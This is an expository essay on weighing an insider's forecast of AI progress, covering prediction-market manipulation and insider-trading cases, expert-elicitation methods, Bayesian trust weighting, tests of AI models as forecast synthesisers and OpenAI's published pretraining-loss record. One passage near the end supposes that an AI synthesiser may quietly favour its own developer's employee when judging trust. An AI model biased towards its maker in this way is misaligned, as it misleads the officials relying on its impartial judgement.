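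Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. They moved prices by four points at an average cost of $15.72. The gap seemed to close faster than in the first experiment, but prices in the pushed-up markets were still higher on every day they recorded. Neither experiment shows what would happen in a market with millions of dollars at stake, where moving the price costs far more but a large bet may also look more convincing.

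Their simulations suggest why false prices last. Traders who ignore the price when forming their beliefs bet against a distortion and partly undo it. If traders instead treat the price as the best available forecast, nobody bets against the distortion and it never goes away. This is a problem for the official, because E's real news can influence the outsiders only if they let the price change their minds, which would also let a false price persist.

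Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran an experiment in which managers could base decisions on market prices. When manipulators were present, managers made too little use of the information in the prices. Suspicion of manipulation also led to worse decisions, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

### Bets on AI companies

OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential company information to trade on prediction markets, including Polymarket, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The dismissal became public in February 2026, but OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

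Other bets on OpenAI have looked suspicious. VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) repeats WIRED's count of 77 positions in 60 cryptocurrency wallets. The positions were on the launches of the video generator Sora, GPT-5 and a web browser, and on Sam Altman's return as chief executive after the board removed him in 2023. In one cluster, 13 new wallets bet more than $309,000. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes a smaller case from December 2025, in which a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000.

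Good timing doesn't prove that a trader had inside information. In November 2026, researchers at Vanderbilt University flagged an account that had bet $622,608 on a Senate race in Michigan the day before a favourable poll came out. The Block's *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory* (2026) found that the trader had a long history of large, risky bets and had kept the position until Election Day, whereas someone with advance knowledge of the poll could have sold as soon as it moved the price. Anyone who searches thousands of accounts for well-timed wins will find some that were just lucky.

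In the best-documented case, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering in May 2026. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he used confidential search data to bet on Google's annual list of the most-searched people, risking $2,754,092 over seven weeks and making about $1.2 million.

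According to the complaint, as reported in CryptoPotato's *Google Engineer Accused of Turning Secret Search Data*, Spagnuolo looked at the data on 15 October 2025 and bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar the next day. On 27 November, he looked again and saw that the singer D4vd had moved ahead. About three hours later, he used his account, "AlphaRaccoon", to bet on D4vd, whose market odds were close to zero. WBJB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) quotes messages in a chat forum telling people to check what AlphaRaccoon was buying, so the information could spread through traders copying the account as well as through its own trades.

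As far as anyone has disclosed, none of these bets was about what an AI model could do. The OpenAI bets were mostly about release dates, and the Google bets were about company data. Betting on a release date makes sense for someone who wants a safe profit, because the date is a simple fact that many employees may know shortly beforehand.

Bets on release dates could still help the official, whose question depends on a release. E's forecast of 0.80 implied a probability of 0.71 that the company would release its model in time. If a market on the release date stood at 0.40, and E was right that the model would pass, the same formula would give

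0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58

The programme would still be worthwhile, but by a much smaller margin than E's own number suggests.

### What the law and the exchanges allow

US law is less strict on prediction markets than on shares, but it still bans trading on misused confidential information. Prosecutors had brought one earlier case, against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US soldier. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* alleges that Van Dyke made more than $400,000 from bets based on secret plans to capture Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela.

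Both cases include a charge under commodities law, whose reach is unclear. To prove that charge against Van Dyke, prosecutors must show that the contracts were "swaps", which must depend on an event with potential financial, economic or commercial consequences. Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in late October to dismiss the charges but left the swap question for later. The judge decided that secret military plans count as property under the fraud statutes, which helps the wire fraud charge. In November, another New York judge ruled that contracts on sports events were not swaps, according to The Block's *New York federal judge denies Novig's injunction bid* (2026). The release of a major AI model has more obvious commercial consequences than a football match, so a contract on it would probably fit the definition more easily.

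No ruling on this point has yet been reported in Spagnuolo's case. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), his lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges. The commodities charge carries up to 10 years in prison, and the other two carry up to 20 years each.

The exchanges have also become stricter. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that Polymarket and its rival Kalshi had courted people with inside information, describing their bets as a useful "signal". Polymarket has since rewritten its rules, which now forbid trading by anyone who may have confidential information about an event or could influence it, according to Associated Press' *Google employee charged with using confidential search data* (2026). Kalshi imposed a two-year suspension and a $20,000 fine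 on a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast over about $4,000 of trades, as Associated Press (2026) reported. It also banned three political candidates for five years for betting on their own races.

Under rules like these, E should not trade on the official's question. An official who wants E's information from a public market would be relying on E to break the rules.

### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

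The argument for letting insiders trade is that the official wants the price to reflect the best evidence, and E has it. If E trades honestly, the price moves from near 0.30, where it would otherwise stay, to 0.80, and E is paid for the information without anyone having to judge E's credibility.

One objection is that in a market with no sponsor, E's profit comes from other traders. If E buys 1,000 contracts from the outsiders at $0.30 and the right price is $0.80, they lose $500 on average. People who keep losing to insiders may stop trading, and the market then loses the public evidence they brought. It also becomes easier to manipulate. Rasooly and Rozzi found that markets with fewer traders were slower to correct a false price. A sponsored market maker reduces this problem by paying for E's information, though outsiders who bet against E will still lose on average.

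Another objection is that E may have no right to sell the information. Google told the Associated Press that using its confidential material to place bets was a serious breach of its policies. An AI company also has reason to object, because rivals could learn its launch plans from a sudden jump in the price.

Markets can also reward people for changing the outcome. Suppose a market on whether a model will be released by a deadline stands at 0.80, with liquidity of $1,000. A manager who can delay the launch past the deadline could bet against release until the price fell to 0.01, delay the model and make about $1,600. The price would turn out to be accurate, but only because the manager delayed the launch. Release dates are especially vulnerable because a few people decide them. One employee would find it harder to change a finished model's score on a test run by an outside body.

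A company could avoid some of these problems by running its own market for employees, as Hewlett-Packard did. Staff would then trade with their employer's permission, and the company could keep the bets small and exclude whoever sets the launch date. But the official would see the price only if the company shared it, and a company with a stake in the official's decision might share only the prices that suited it.

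### How accurate are markets on AI?

No study seems to have scored prediction markets separately on AI questions, but their general record is good. Rasooly and Rozzi report that events priced near 40% on Manifold have happened about 40% of the time, and that Manifold's Brier scores are only slightly worse than those of Metaculus. But many of those questions were about politics, sport or other subjects where progress doesn't accelerate. Most groups of outsiders have underestimated AI progress, and a market made up of the same people could easily share that error.

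A market gives anyone who spots such an error an incentive to correct it, but the incentive is weak when the answer is years away. Suppose a contract on an AI milestone four years away costs $0.75 and a trader thinks it is worth $0.80. The expected return is 6.7% over four years, or about 1.6% a year, less than many savings accounts pay. Prices for distant milestones can therefore stay wrong even when some traders know better. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded questions that would settle after 2025 from their main experiment, and suggest that very long-run markets may be easier to manipulate.

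Inside information can also fail to reach the price when the event is soon. A week before Google published its list, the market still gave D4vd almost no chance of coming first, even though Google says the tool Spagnuolo used was available to all its employees. Most employees who could have corrected the price either didn't look or didn't bet, and stricter rules will presumably keep more of them away. If a market on the official's question stayed at 0.30, the official couldn't conclude that insiders had no news.

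## Putting one person or model in charge of the group judgement

A market price doesn't show the reasons behind it, so the official could instead appoint a synthesiser, meaning a person, team or AI model that turns the panel's forecasts and reasons into one group judgement. Unlike a formula, a synthesiser can ask E the reasons for the 0.80 forecast, find out whether D misread the question and allow for any shares E owns. But the quality of the group judgement then depends on how well the synthesiser judges the forecasters.

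### Delphi and IDEA

Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Nicholas Rescher developed the Delphi method at RAND, a US research organisation, early in the Cold War to forecast how technology would change warfare. Experts answer a questionnaire separately. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts answer again. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle. Because the answers are anonymous, senior or forceful members can't use their rank or forcefulness to sway the others.

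Delphi's record is mixed. In one business case from 1977, Delphi forecasts of a new product's first two years of sales were within 3% or 4%, while unstructured forecasts had errors of about 20%. But if the experts are misinformed, more rounds may only make them more confident. The facilitator also has little control over people who never meet. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, says that the European Food Safety Authority's first attempt at a version that asks for probabilities failed because the experts had not read or not understood their emailed instructions.

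On the official's panel, anonymity would also prevent A to D from knowing that the 0.80 came from someone who had seen an unreleased model, or whether that person owned shares in the developer. They would need to know that the person had seen the model to take the number seriously, and whether the person owned shares to judge how far to doubt it.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a proper discussion. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, sets out the steps. Each expert first answers alone. For a probability, they give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess. The best guess comes last because people who start with one tend to stay too close to it.

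For a quantity such as a test score, experts also say how sure they are that their range contains the truth, and the analyst rescales the ranges to a common level. Suppose C's best guess for a score is 50%, with a lower limit of 40%, and C is 60% sure of the range. The lower limit of C's 80% range is then

50 − (50 − 40) × (80/60) ≈ 37

The experts see each other's answers under code names and discuss them. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. Everyone then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst averages these. The discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and nobody has to agree.

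Hemming and colleagues give an example in which experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. The first-round mean was 10.16, even though all but one of the experts had answered 0.50 or less. After a discussion, three people changed their estimates and the mean fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. The first-round median would have been 0.50 or less, so a formula could have produced most of this improvement. But the median would also have ignored the unusual answer if that expert had just come back from counting the starfish. The discussion let the group find out why the answer was unusual, and the official needs to find out the same about E's.

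*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a larger trial in which 76 people, randomly divided into eight groups, forecast 14 events on the same reef. It reports that the protocol improved the judgements of these forecasters, who had no obvious stake in the outcomes.

### What an impartial observer would believe

In Delphi and IDEA, a formula still produces the final number. The Sheffield framework, or SHELF, asks the group to produce it. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the framework, and a workshop runs as follows:

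1. The organisers recruit four to eight experts and collect the relevant evidence in a dossier, to which the experts can add.
2. The facilitator records each expert's field and any conflicts of interest, and trains the group in making probability judgements.
3. Each expert privately writes down a plausible range, a median and two quartiles.
4. The facilitator reveals these judgements and leads a discussion, in which the experts explain their reasons by pointing to the dossier.
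5. The group agrees on the probabilities that a rational impartial observer would give after seeing the judgements and hearing the discussion.
6. The facilitator fits a distribution to those probabilities and checks it with the group.

Experts usually still disagree after a long discussion, and a forced compromise may be a number that none of them believes. In the fifth step, experts instead judge what an imaginary observer would conclude, which lets them accept that somebody else's argument was strong without giving up their own view. O'Hagan reports that in his experience experts have never failed to agree on the observer's beliefs. This makes the method practical, but it isn't evidence that the agreed numbers are accurate.

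O'Hagan describes a 2014 workshop he facilitated for the UK Department of Health, in which five experts judged how much the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. The group gave a probability of 0.2 to a rise of more than 4%, although only one member had privately put it below 0.25. O'Hagan says the experts had reasons for the lower number, but they are missing from the written record. Without them, a reader has good reason to wonder whether the discussion made the group overconfident.

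The wording of a question can also change the answer. In a small experiment, O'Hagan asked people on a training course how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics. Those who saw a single category for "less than 60" gave it an average probability of 0.077, while those who saw it split into two categories gave them a total of 0.104. Similarly, a synthesiser who listed several ways a model could pass the test might get a higher forecast than one who only asked whether it would pass.

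E would cause two problems for SHELF. E probably can't put confidential results in the dossier, so the outsiders would have to discuss evidence they can't see. The record of the discussion also leaves out who said what, which helps people speak freely. So although the facilitator records conflicts of interest, a later reader can't tell which arguments came from the person with a stake. O'Hagan advises asking experts with very fixed opinions to send their views in writing instead of attending. The official could ask E to do the same, and let the outsiders discuss E's written evidence without E in the room.

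Nobody knows which procedure is most accurate. O'Hagan says that a proper test would have to randomly assign many genuine experts to different procedures, on questions in their own fields, and that researchers have considered this impractical. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five protocols for healthcare decisions, including all three described here, because no prescriptive guidance was available.

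### Putting a number on trust

An impartial synthesiser would still have to decide how far to believe E. In the formula from the first example, 0.30 + 0.50*q*, this means choosing *q*, the probability that E is honest and fully informed. At *q* = 0.6 the group judgement is 0.60. An error of 10 percentage points in *q* changes the judgement by only 5 points, so the synthesiser needs only a good idea of whether *q* is above 0.40, the point at which the programme becomes worthwhile.

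A Bayesian synthesiser works out *q* in two steps, starting with how far to trust E before hearing the forecast and then asking who would be likely to give it. Suppose an honest, informed insider would say about 0.80 only 20% of the time, because most unreleased models aren't that impressive. Suppose also that any other insider would say it 40% of the time. If the official's trust in E starts at 0.75, then

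*q* = (0.75 × 0.20) / (0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.40) = 0.60

The surprising forecast lowers the official's trust in E, but the group judgement still rises from 0.30 to 0.60. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Trust in E before the forecast | Chance that an uninformed or dishonest insider would say 0.80 | *q* | Group judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 10% | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 0.75 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
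| 0.75 | 80% | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 40% | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Intelligence agencies similarly distinguish between a source and what it reports. The Admiralty Code, used in defence and security since the 1940s, gives separate ratings to the reliability of a source and the credibility of the information (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025, *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*). The two ratings can differ, since a reliable source may pass on an implausible story and an unreliable one may be right.

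The synthesiser can also allow for an insider who has real information but exaggerates it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that E honestly believes 0.80, a 30% chance that E believes 0.65 and has added 0.15, and a 30% chance that E knows nothing. The group judgement is then

0.4 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.30 ≈ 0.61

All of this arithmetic is simple. The hard part is choosing the probabilities that go into it.

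### People give advice too little weight

Psychologists have studied a similar choice in what they call judge-adviser experiments. Someone makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that the person moves towards the adviser:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If the official starts at 0.30 and E advises 0.80, this weight equals *q*. An official who ends at 0.45 has acted as though *q* were 0.30.

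In experiments that Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger published in 2000, people estimated the dates of historical events and typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice from others. Phoebe Bailey and colleagues, who combined 129 sets of data in 2022, found that people gave advice an average weight of about 39%. The best weight is 50% when the two judges are equally good and their errors are independent, and it is higher when the adviser is better informed. One explanation for the low weights is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's.

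A weight of 39% would put the official's forecast at 0.495, just too low to start the programme. That would be too cautious if E deserved a *q* of 0.60, and too trusting if E deserved 0.20. The typical participant in these experiments had no reason to suspect the adviser, so the results may not show how an official would treat an adviser with shares. They do suggest that the synthesiser should not be one of the forecasters, because someone with no estimate of their own to defend should find it easier to listen to others.

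Groups also often fail to use facts that only one member knows. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups of four students chose between three candidates for student president. When every student had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate, but only 18% did when the researchers divided the facts so that each student saw only some of that candidate's good points. Psychologists call this a "hidden profile", because the group can identify the best choice only by pooling its facts. Li Lu and colleagues reviewed 65 such studies in 2012 and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

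Chance explains part of this. Suppose each of the five panel members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all five then has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known only to E. The panel could therefore spend most of a meeting on published test results that everyone has already read. A synthesiser can correct this by asking E, before the general discussion, what the others probably don't know.

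### Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire

The official could ask E to declare any shares and expect everyone to allow for them. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this kind of disclosure in a 2005 experiment. Students guessed the value of jars of coins that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jars more closely, sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the student's guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Some of the students whose advisers earned more for high guesses knew about this arrangement.

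| How the adviser was paid | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | $16.50 | $14.20 |
| For high guesses, not disclosed | $20.20 | $16.80 |
| For high guesses, disclosed | $24.20 | $18.10 |

Disclosure made the guessers more suspicious, and the gap between advice and guess rose from about $3.40 to $6.10. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the guesses ended up higher than without disclosure, and the guessers earned less. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and may also have exaggerated more because they expected the guessers to discount their advice.

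Later experiments show that this result depends on the setting. In 2011, the same researchers found a similar effect with estimates of house prices. In 2013, Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found that disclosure neither hurt nor helped. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang had found in 2009 that disclosure worked better when the people receiving advice could punish a biased adviser. In experiments by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. They felt less pressure when they could decide in private.

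Declaring E's shares helps the official only if somebody then acts on the declaration. After E has left the room, the synthesiser should write down how much lower *q* is because of the shares. It would also help to get E's forecast before mentioning the shares, so that E has less opportunity to increase it in response.

### Secret evidence seems better than it is

E's evidence is also secret, which may make a synthesiser trust it too much. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd) reports three experiments on how people judge information about US foreign policy. One used two real government papers from 1995 that took opposite sides on whether to intervene in a sale of fighter jets. The researchers told participants that one paper, chosen at random, had been classified and that the other had always been public. Most people thought the "classified" paper was more accurate and better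 reasoned, according to the researchers' own article in The New York Times, *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* In another experiment, people who believed that a 1978 memo on selling jets to Taiwan had been secret thought the government's decision was wiser.

The effect was modest. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, gives average quality ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information on a scale from 1 to 11, a difference of about 5% of the scale. If secrecy raised *q* by 5 percentage points, the group judgement would rise by only 0.025. Secret information is also sometimes better, so extra trust isn't always wrong, but it is a mistake to trust E just because the model is unreleased, without asking what E saw it do.

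In 2013, David Ignatius of The Washington Post wrote that the top forecasters in a government tournament had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. This seems to show that secret evidence is worth little, and many people have since repeated it as a victory for superforecasters over analysts with classified access.

The main evidence is a study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues that compared forecasts from the Good Judgment Project with an internal prediction market for US intelligence analysts on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. But they accept that the study did not compare superforecasters directly with analysts. The project's best method used forecasts from ordinary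 participants as well as superforecasters. It also weighted people by their records and extremised the result, so some of its advantage may have come from the way it combined forecasts.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Arb, 2022) gives other reasons for doubt. Goldstein and colleagues picked the winning method after seeing the results, although several others were almost as accurate. The outsiders and the analysts did about equally well when both groups used prediction markets, and the outsiders' plain average was notably worse than the analysts' forecasts. A reader who had worked on the subject added that the analysts may have answered questions outside their specialities. It is also unclear how many of the 139 questions had relevant secret evidence. We can therefore learn a lot from the study about aggregation methods, but very little about how much E's access helps.

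Another study looked at people who read finished intelligence reports, which is closer to a synthesiser's job. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found that reading the reports did not make analysts more accurate on average. The reports used phrases such as "it is likely that", so readers had to turn the words into probabilities. The average Brier scores of these translations ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, depending on the reader. Arb notes that David Mandel found a correlation of 0.98 between the accuracy of readers' own forecasts and the accuracy of their translations. There seem to have been only five readers, but the result suggests that they were partly reading their own opinions into the reports. In *Too soon to tell* (2019), Mandel also objected to the comparison between the reports and the analysts' prediction market,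 because people who choose to join a market may be better forecasters than their colleagues. The synthesiser can avoid the translation problem by insisting that E give a number.

### The International AI Safety Report

The best-known attempt to have one team summarise expert opinion on AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the first full edition, published in January 2025, and 96 experts contributed. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content.

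Staff from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts. This is a sensible way to use people like E, because they can correct mistakes and point to evidence but can't decide what the report concludes. This limits the influence of their stake without anyone having to measure it. However, readers can see only which companies took part, not how their comments changed the text, so they can't judge whether the writers gave the companies too much or too little weight.

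Bengio's team handled disagreement mainly by describing it. On the most important question for forecasters, the team concluded that AI capabilities might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years. This was a fair account of expert opinion in 2025, but no later event could prove it wrong, so nobody can use a Brier score to check how well the team weighed the experts. The official would learn why people disagree but would still have to choose a number.

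A large synthesis is also slow. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done much better than earlier models on several difficult tests. Bengio added a note about the results before publication. Staff at OpenAI presumably knew about some of them while the writers were still working. A second edition followed in February 2026, but a yearly report can't keep up with evidence that changes every month. The team could make its judgements easier to check by adding a few probabilities with deadlines, such as the chance that a public model will pass a named test before the next edition.

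### AI models as synthesisers

An AI model can read every forecaster's reasons in seconds, and again whenever the evidence changes, but it may not weigh them well. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested a procedure much like Delphi on 202 questions from a forecasting tournament. Groups of three language models made separate forecasts, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, and others contained three copies of one model. The researchers either gave all three members the same background information or divided it among them.

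They scored each group's median by log loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so lower scores are better.

| Group | Information | Before discussion | After discussion | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
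| Copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

Discussion seems to have helped groups of different models slightly. With shared information, the typical probability they gave to the right answer rose from about 0.61 to 0.62 (p = 0.017). Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without adjusting for this, and with the usual adjustment even that result would narrowly miss statistical significance. Groups made up of copies of one model did not improve, perhaps because the copies make the same mistakes.

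The groups with divided information did not show whether AI models avoid the hidden-profile problem, because the background information was almost useless. Models that had all of it did not forecast significantly better than models that had none, so the groups had little to gain from combining it. A better test would give one model a fact that clearly changes the answer, as E's evidence might, and check whether the group's forecast moves far enough.

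*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a supervisor model combines forecasts from ten AI agents. The agents search the news and forecast independently. The supervisor reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs new searches to settle them, for example by checking a base rate. It then revises the forecast and rates its confidence in the change. The system uses the revision only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the plain mean of the ten forecasts. The researchers, who work at the investment firm Bridgewater, compared this method with simpler ways of combining the forecasts.

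| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor that runs new searches | 0.1125 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Mean | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor that only reads the forecasts | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor that picks one of the ten | 0.1191 |

An AI supervisor that only read the forecasts did worse than their mean. Alur and colleagues examined the models' reasoning and found that they gave too much weight to outliers. People in judge-adviser experiments tend to give outliers too little. E is the outlier on the official's panel, so an AI synthesiser might lean towards E's 0.80 just because it stands out, even if E had misread the question.

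The supervisor beat the mean only when it could search for new evidence, and by only 0.0015. Part of that gain may be false, because the test used past questions and Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date. They found that this made little difference overall, but their check left out the system's later steps, apparently including the supervisor's own searches. More importantly for the official, a news search won't find the test results of an unreleased model. The supervisor could check a base rate that A had quoted, but it would have to take E's word for the rest.

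Alur and colleagues also found that language models' forecasts stay too close to 0.50, so the system's last step extremises the forecast by multiplying its log odds by √3. Extremising improved the scores in their tests but would move the official's mean in the wrong direction, from 0.40 to 0.33.

Neither study included a source with a motive to mislead. In the experiment on biased advice described earlier, language models played the adviser who wanted a higher number, not the synthesiser who had to correct for that bias. Researchers could fill this gap by repeating the coin-jar experiment with an AI model as the guesser, telling it how each adviser was paid, and checking whether it discounted the advice enough. Until someone does this, there is no good reason to assume that a model would set *q* better than a careful person.

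The synthesiser's developer may have a stake too. Suppose E works for OpenAI and the official asks an OpenAI model how far to trust E. The model may favour E even if nobody intended it to, because it may have learned to describe its maker's products favourably. The official can test for this by giving the model the same file twice with only the company names changed. If *q* rises when E works for the model's own developer, the official should use a different model.

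Using models from several developers would also help, and Schneider and Schramm's results suggest that a mixed group may forecast better as well. But rival developers can share an interest in making AI progress look fast. Someone with no connection to the developers should therefore set *q* first, without seeing the models' answers, and then ask the models to look for mistakes in the reasoning behind it.

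## Making insiders' claims checkable

The synthesiser has to guess how far to trust E because E has given only a number. If E could show the official the unreleased model's test results, the official could judge them directly. E's motives would then affect only which results E chose to show.

### When silence gives the answer away

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that people with something to hide can end up revealing it. In their models, unlike in cheap talk, the informed party can stay silent but can't lie, for example because a buyer can inspect the goods.

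Suppose E's company has run the official's test on its unreleased model and wants the official's forecast to be as high as possible. It can show the result or say nothing.

| Result | Chance of this result | Right forecast once the official sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20% | 0.80 |
| Middling | 40% | 0.30 |
| Weak | 40% | 0.05 |

Before learning anything, the official's forecast is the average of these, 0.30. The argument then goes as follows:

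1. If the official kept to 0.30 whenever the company was silent, a company with a strong result would show it and get 0.80.
2. The official would then know that a silent company had a middling or a weak result. These are equally likely, so the forecast after silence would fall to 0.175. A company with a middling result would now do better by showing it and getting 0.30.
3. That leaves only companies with weak results saying nothing, so the official reads silence as 0.05.

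The official learns the result in every case without relying on anyone's good character. But this works only if the official knows that the company has a result and which way it wants the forecast to move, and if the company loses nothing by showing the result.

### Why silence is usually ambiguous

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when listeners don't know whether the evidence exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company hasn't run the test. A silent company may then have a weak result or no result at all, and the official's forecast after silence is

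(0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.05) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 0.23

A company with a weak result now prefers to stay silent, because silence gets it 0.23 and disclosure would get it 0.05. A company with a middling result still discloses it. Bad results are easier to hide when the company is more likely to have no result to show.

| Chance that the company has no result | Forecast after silence |
|---|---|
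| 0% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.29 |

Confidentiality agreements have a similar effect. Suppose every insider has seen a result, but half of them must keep quiet about it whatever it was. The forecast after silence is again 0.23, but a silent insider now has a 14% chance of having seen a strong result. The official can't get the insiders bound by these agreements to speak by treating silence as bad news, because they aren't allowed to.

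A company may stay silent about a strong result because publishing it would help rivals copy it or cause alarm, so an official who is wrong about the company's motive can easily misread the silence. The evaluation organisation METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The comparison doesn't show why, and Anthropic might have wanted to avoid alarm or just to keep its methods secret.

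### OpenAI publishes its loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. AI companies rarely share such records. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. This is the same log loss that Schneider and Schramm used to score groups of models, here calculated for each token (a word or part of a word) and averaged over a sample of OpenAI's own computer code.

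GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 0.37 for GPT-3.5 to 0.47 for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

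METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates the rate of progress by fitting two straight lines to the record, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss would take five or six months to fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70, compared with about three years at the old rate.

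A forecaster therefore needs to know why the rate changed, which can't be determined from the numbers. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information already explained most of the jump. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, some of the jump is catching up, and progress could slow again. But if AI is speeding up the research, the faster rate could continue or increase. Outsiders would need to know how much each improvement contributed, and OpenAI has not published that.

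### What outsiders could not check

Outsiders can't run the test because the code is private. Microsoft ran it with OpenAI's permission, and its MAI-2 model scored 0.819, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. This shows that another company can use the test, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's own scores.

Mowshowitz also mentions concerns that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the score. That change came in 2024, so it can't by itself explain a jump in 2026. Changes in training data are harder to rule out. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on datasets and model designs from different years. They compared the models' abilities because loss on a fixed text isn't a fair comparison when the training data differ. If OpenAI's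 newer models trained on more code like its own, the drop in their loss on this test could overstate their gain in general ability.

Loss also leaves out what happens after pretraining. Anthropic maintains an index of model capabilities based on many tests, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives its scores for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
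|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss but is much less capable than o3, because o3 learned to reason through further training that hardly changes the loss. A better loss record would therefore give the official evidence for E's claim that the company's next model is stronger, but wouldn't show that the model can pass the stated test.

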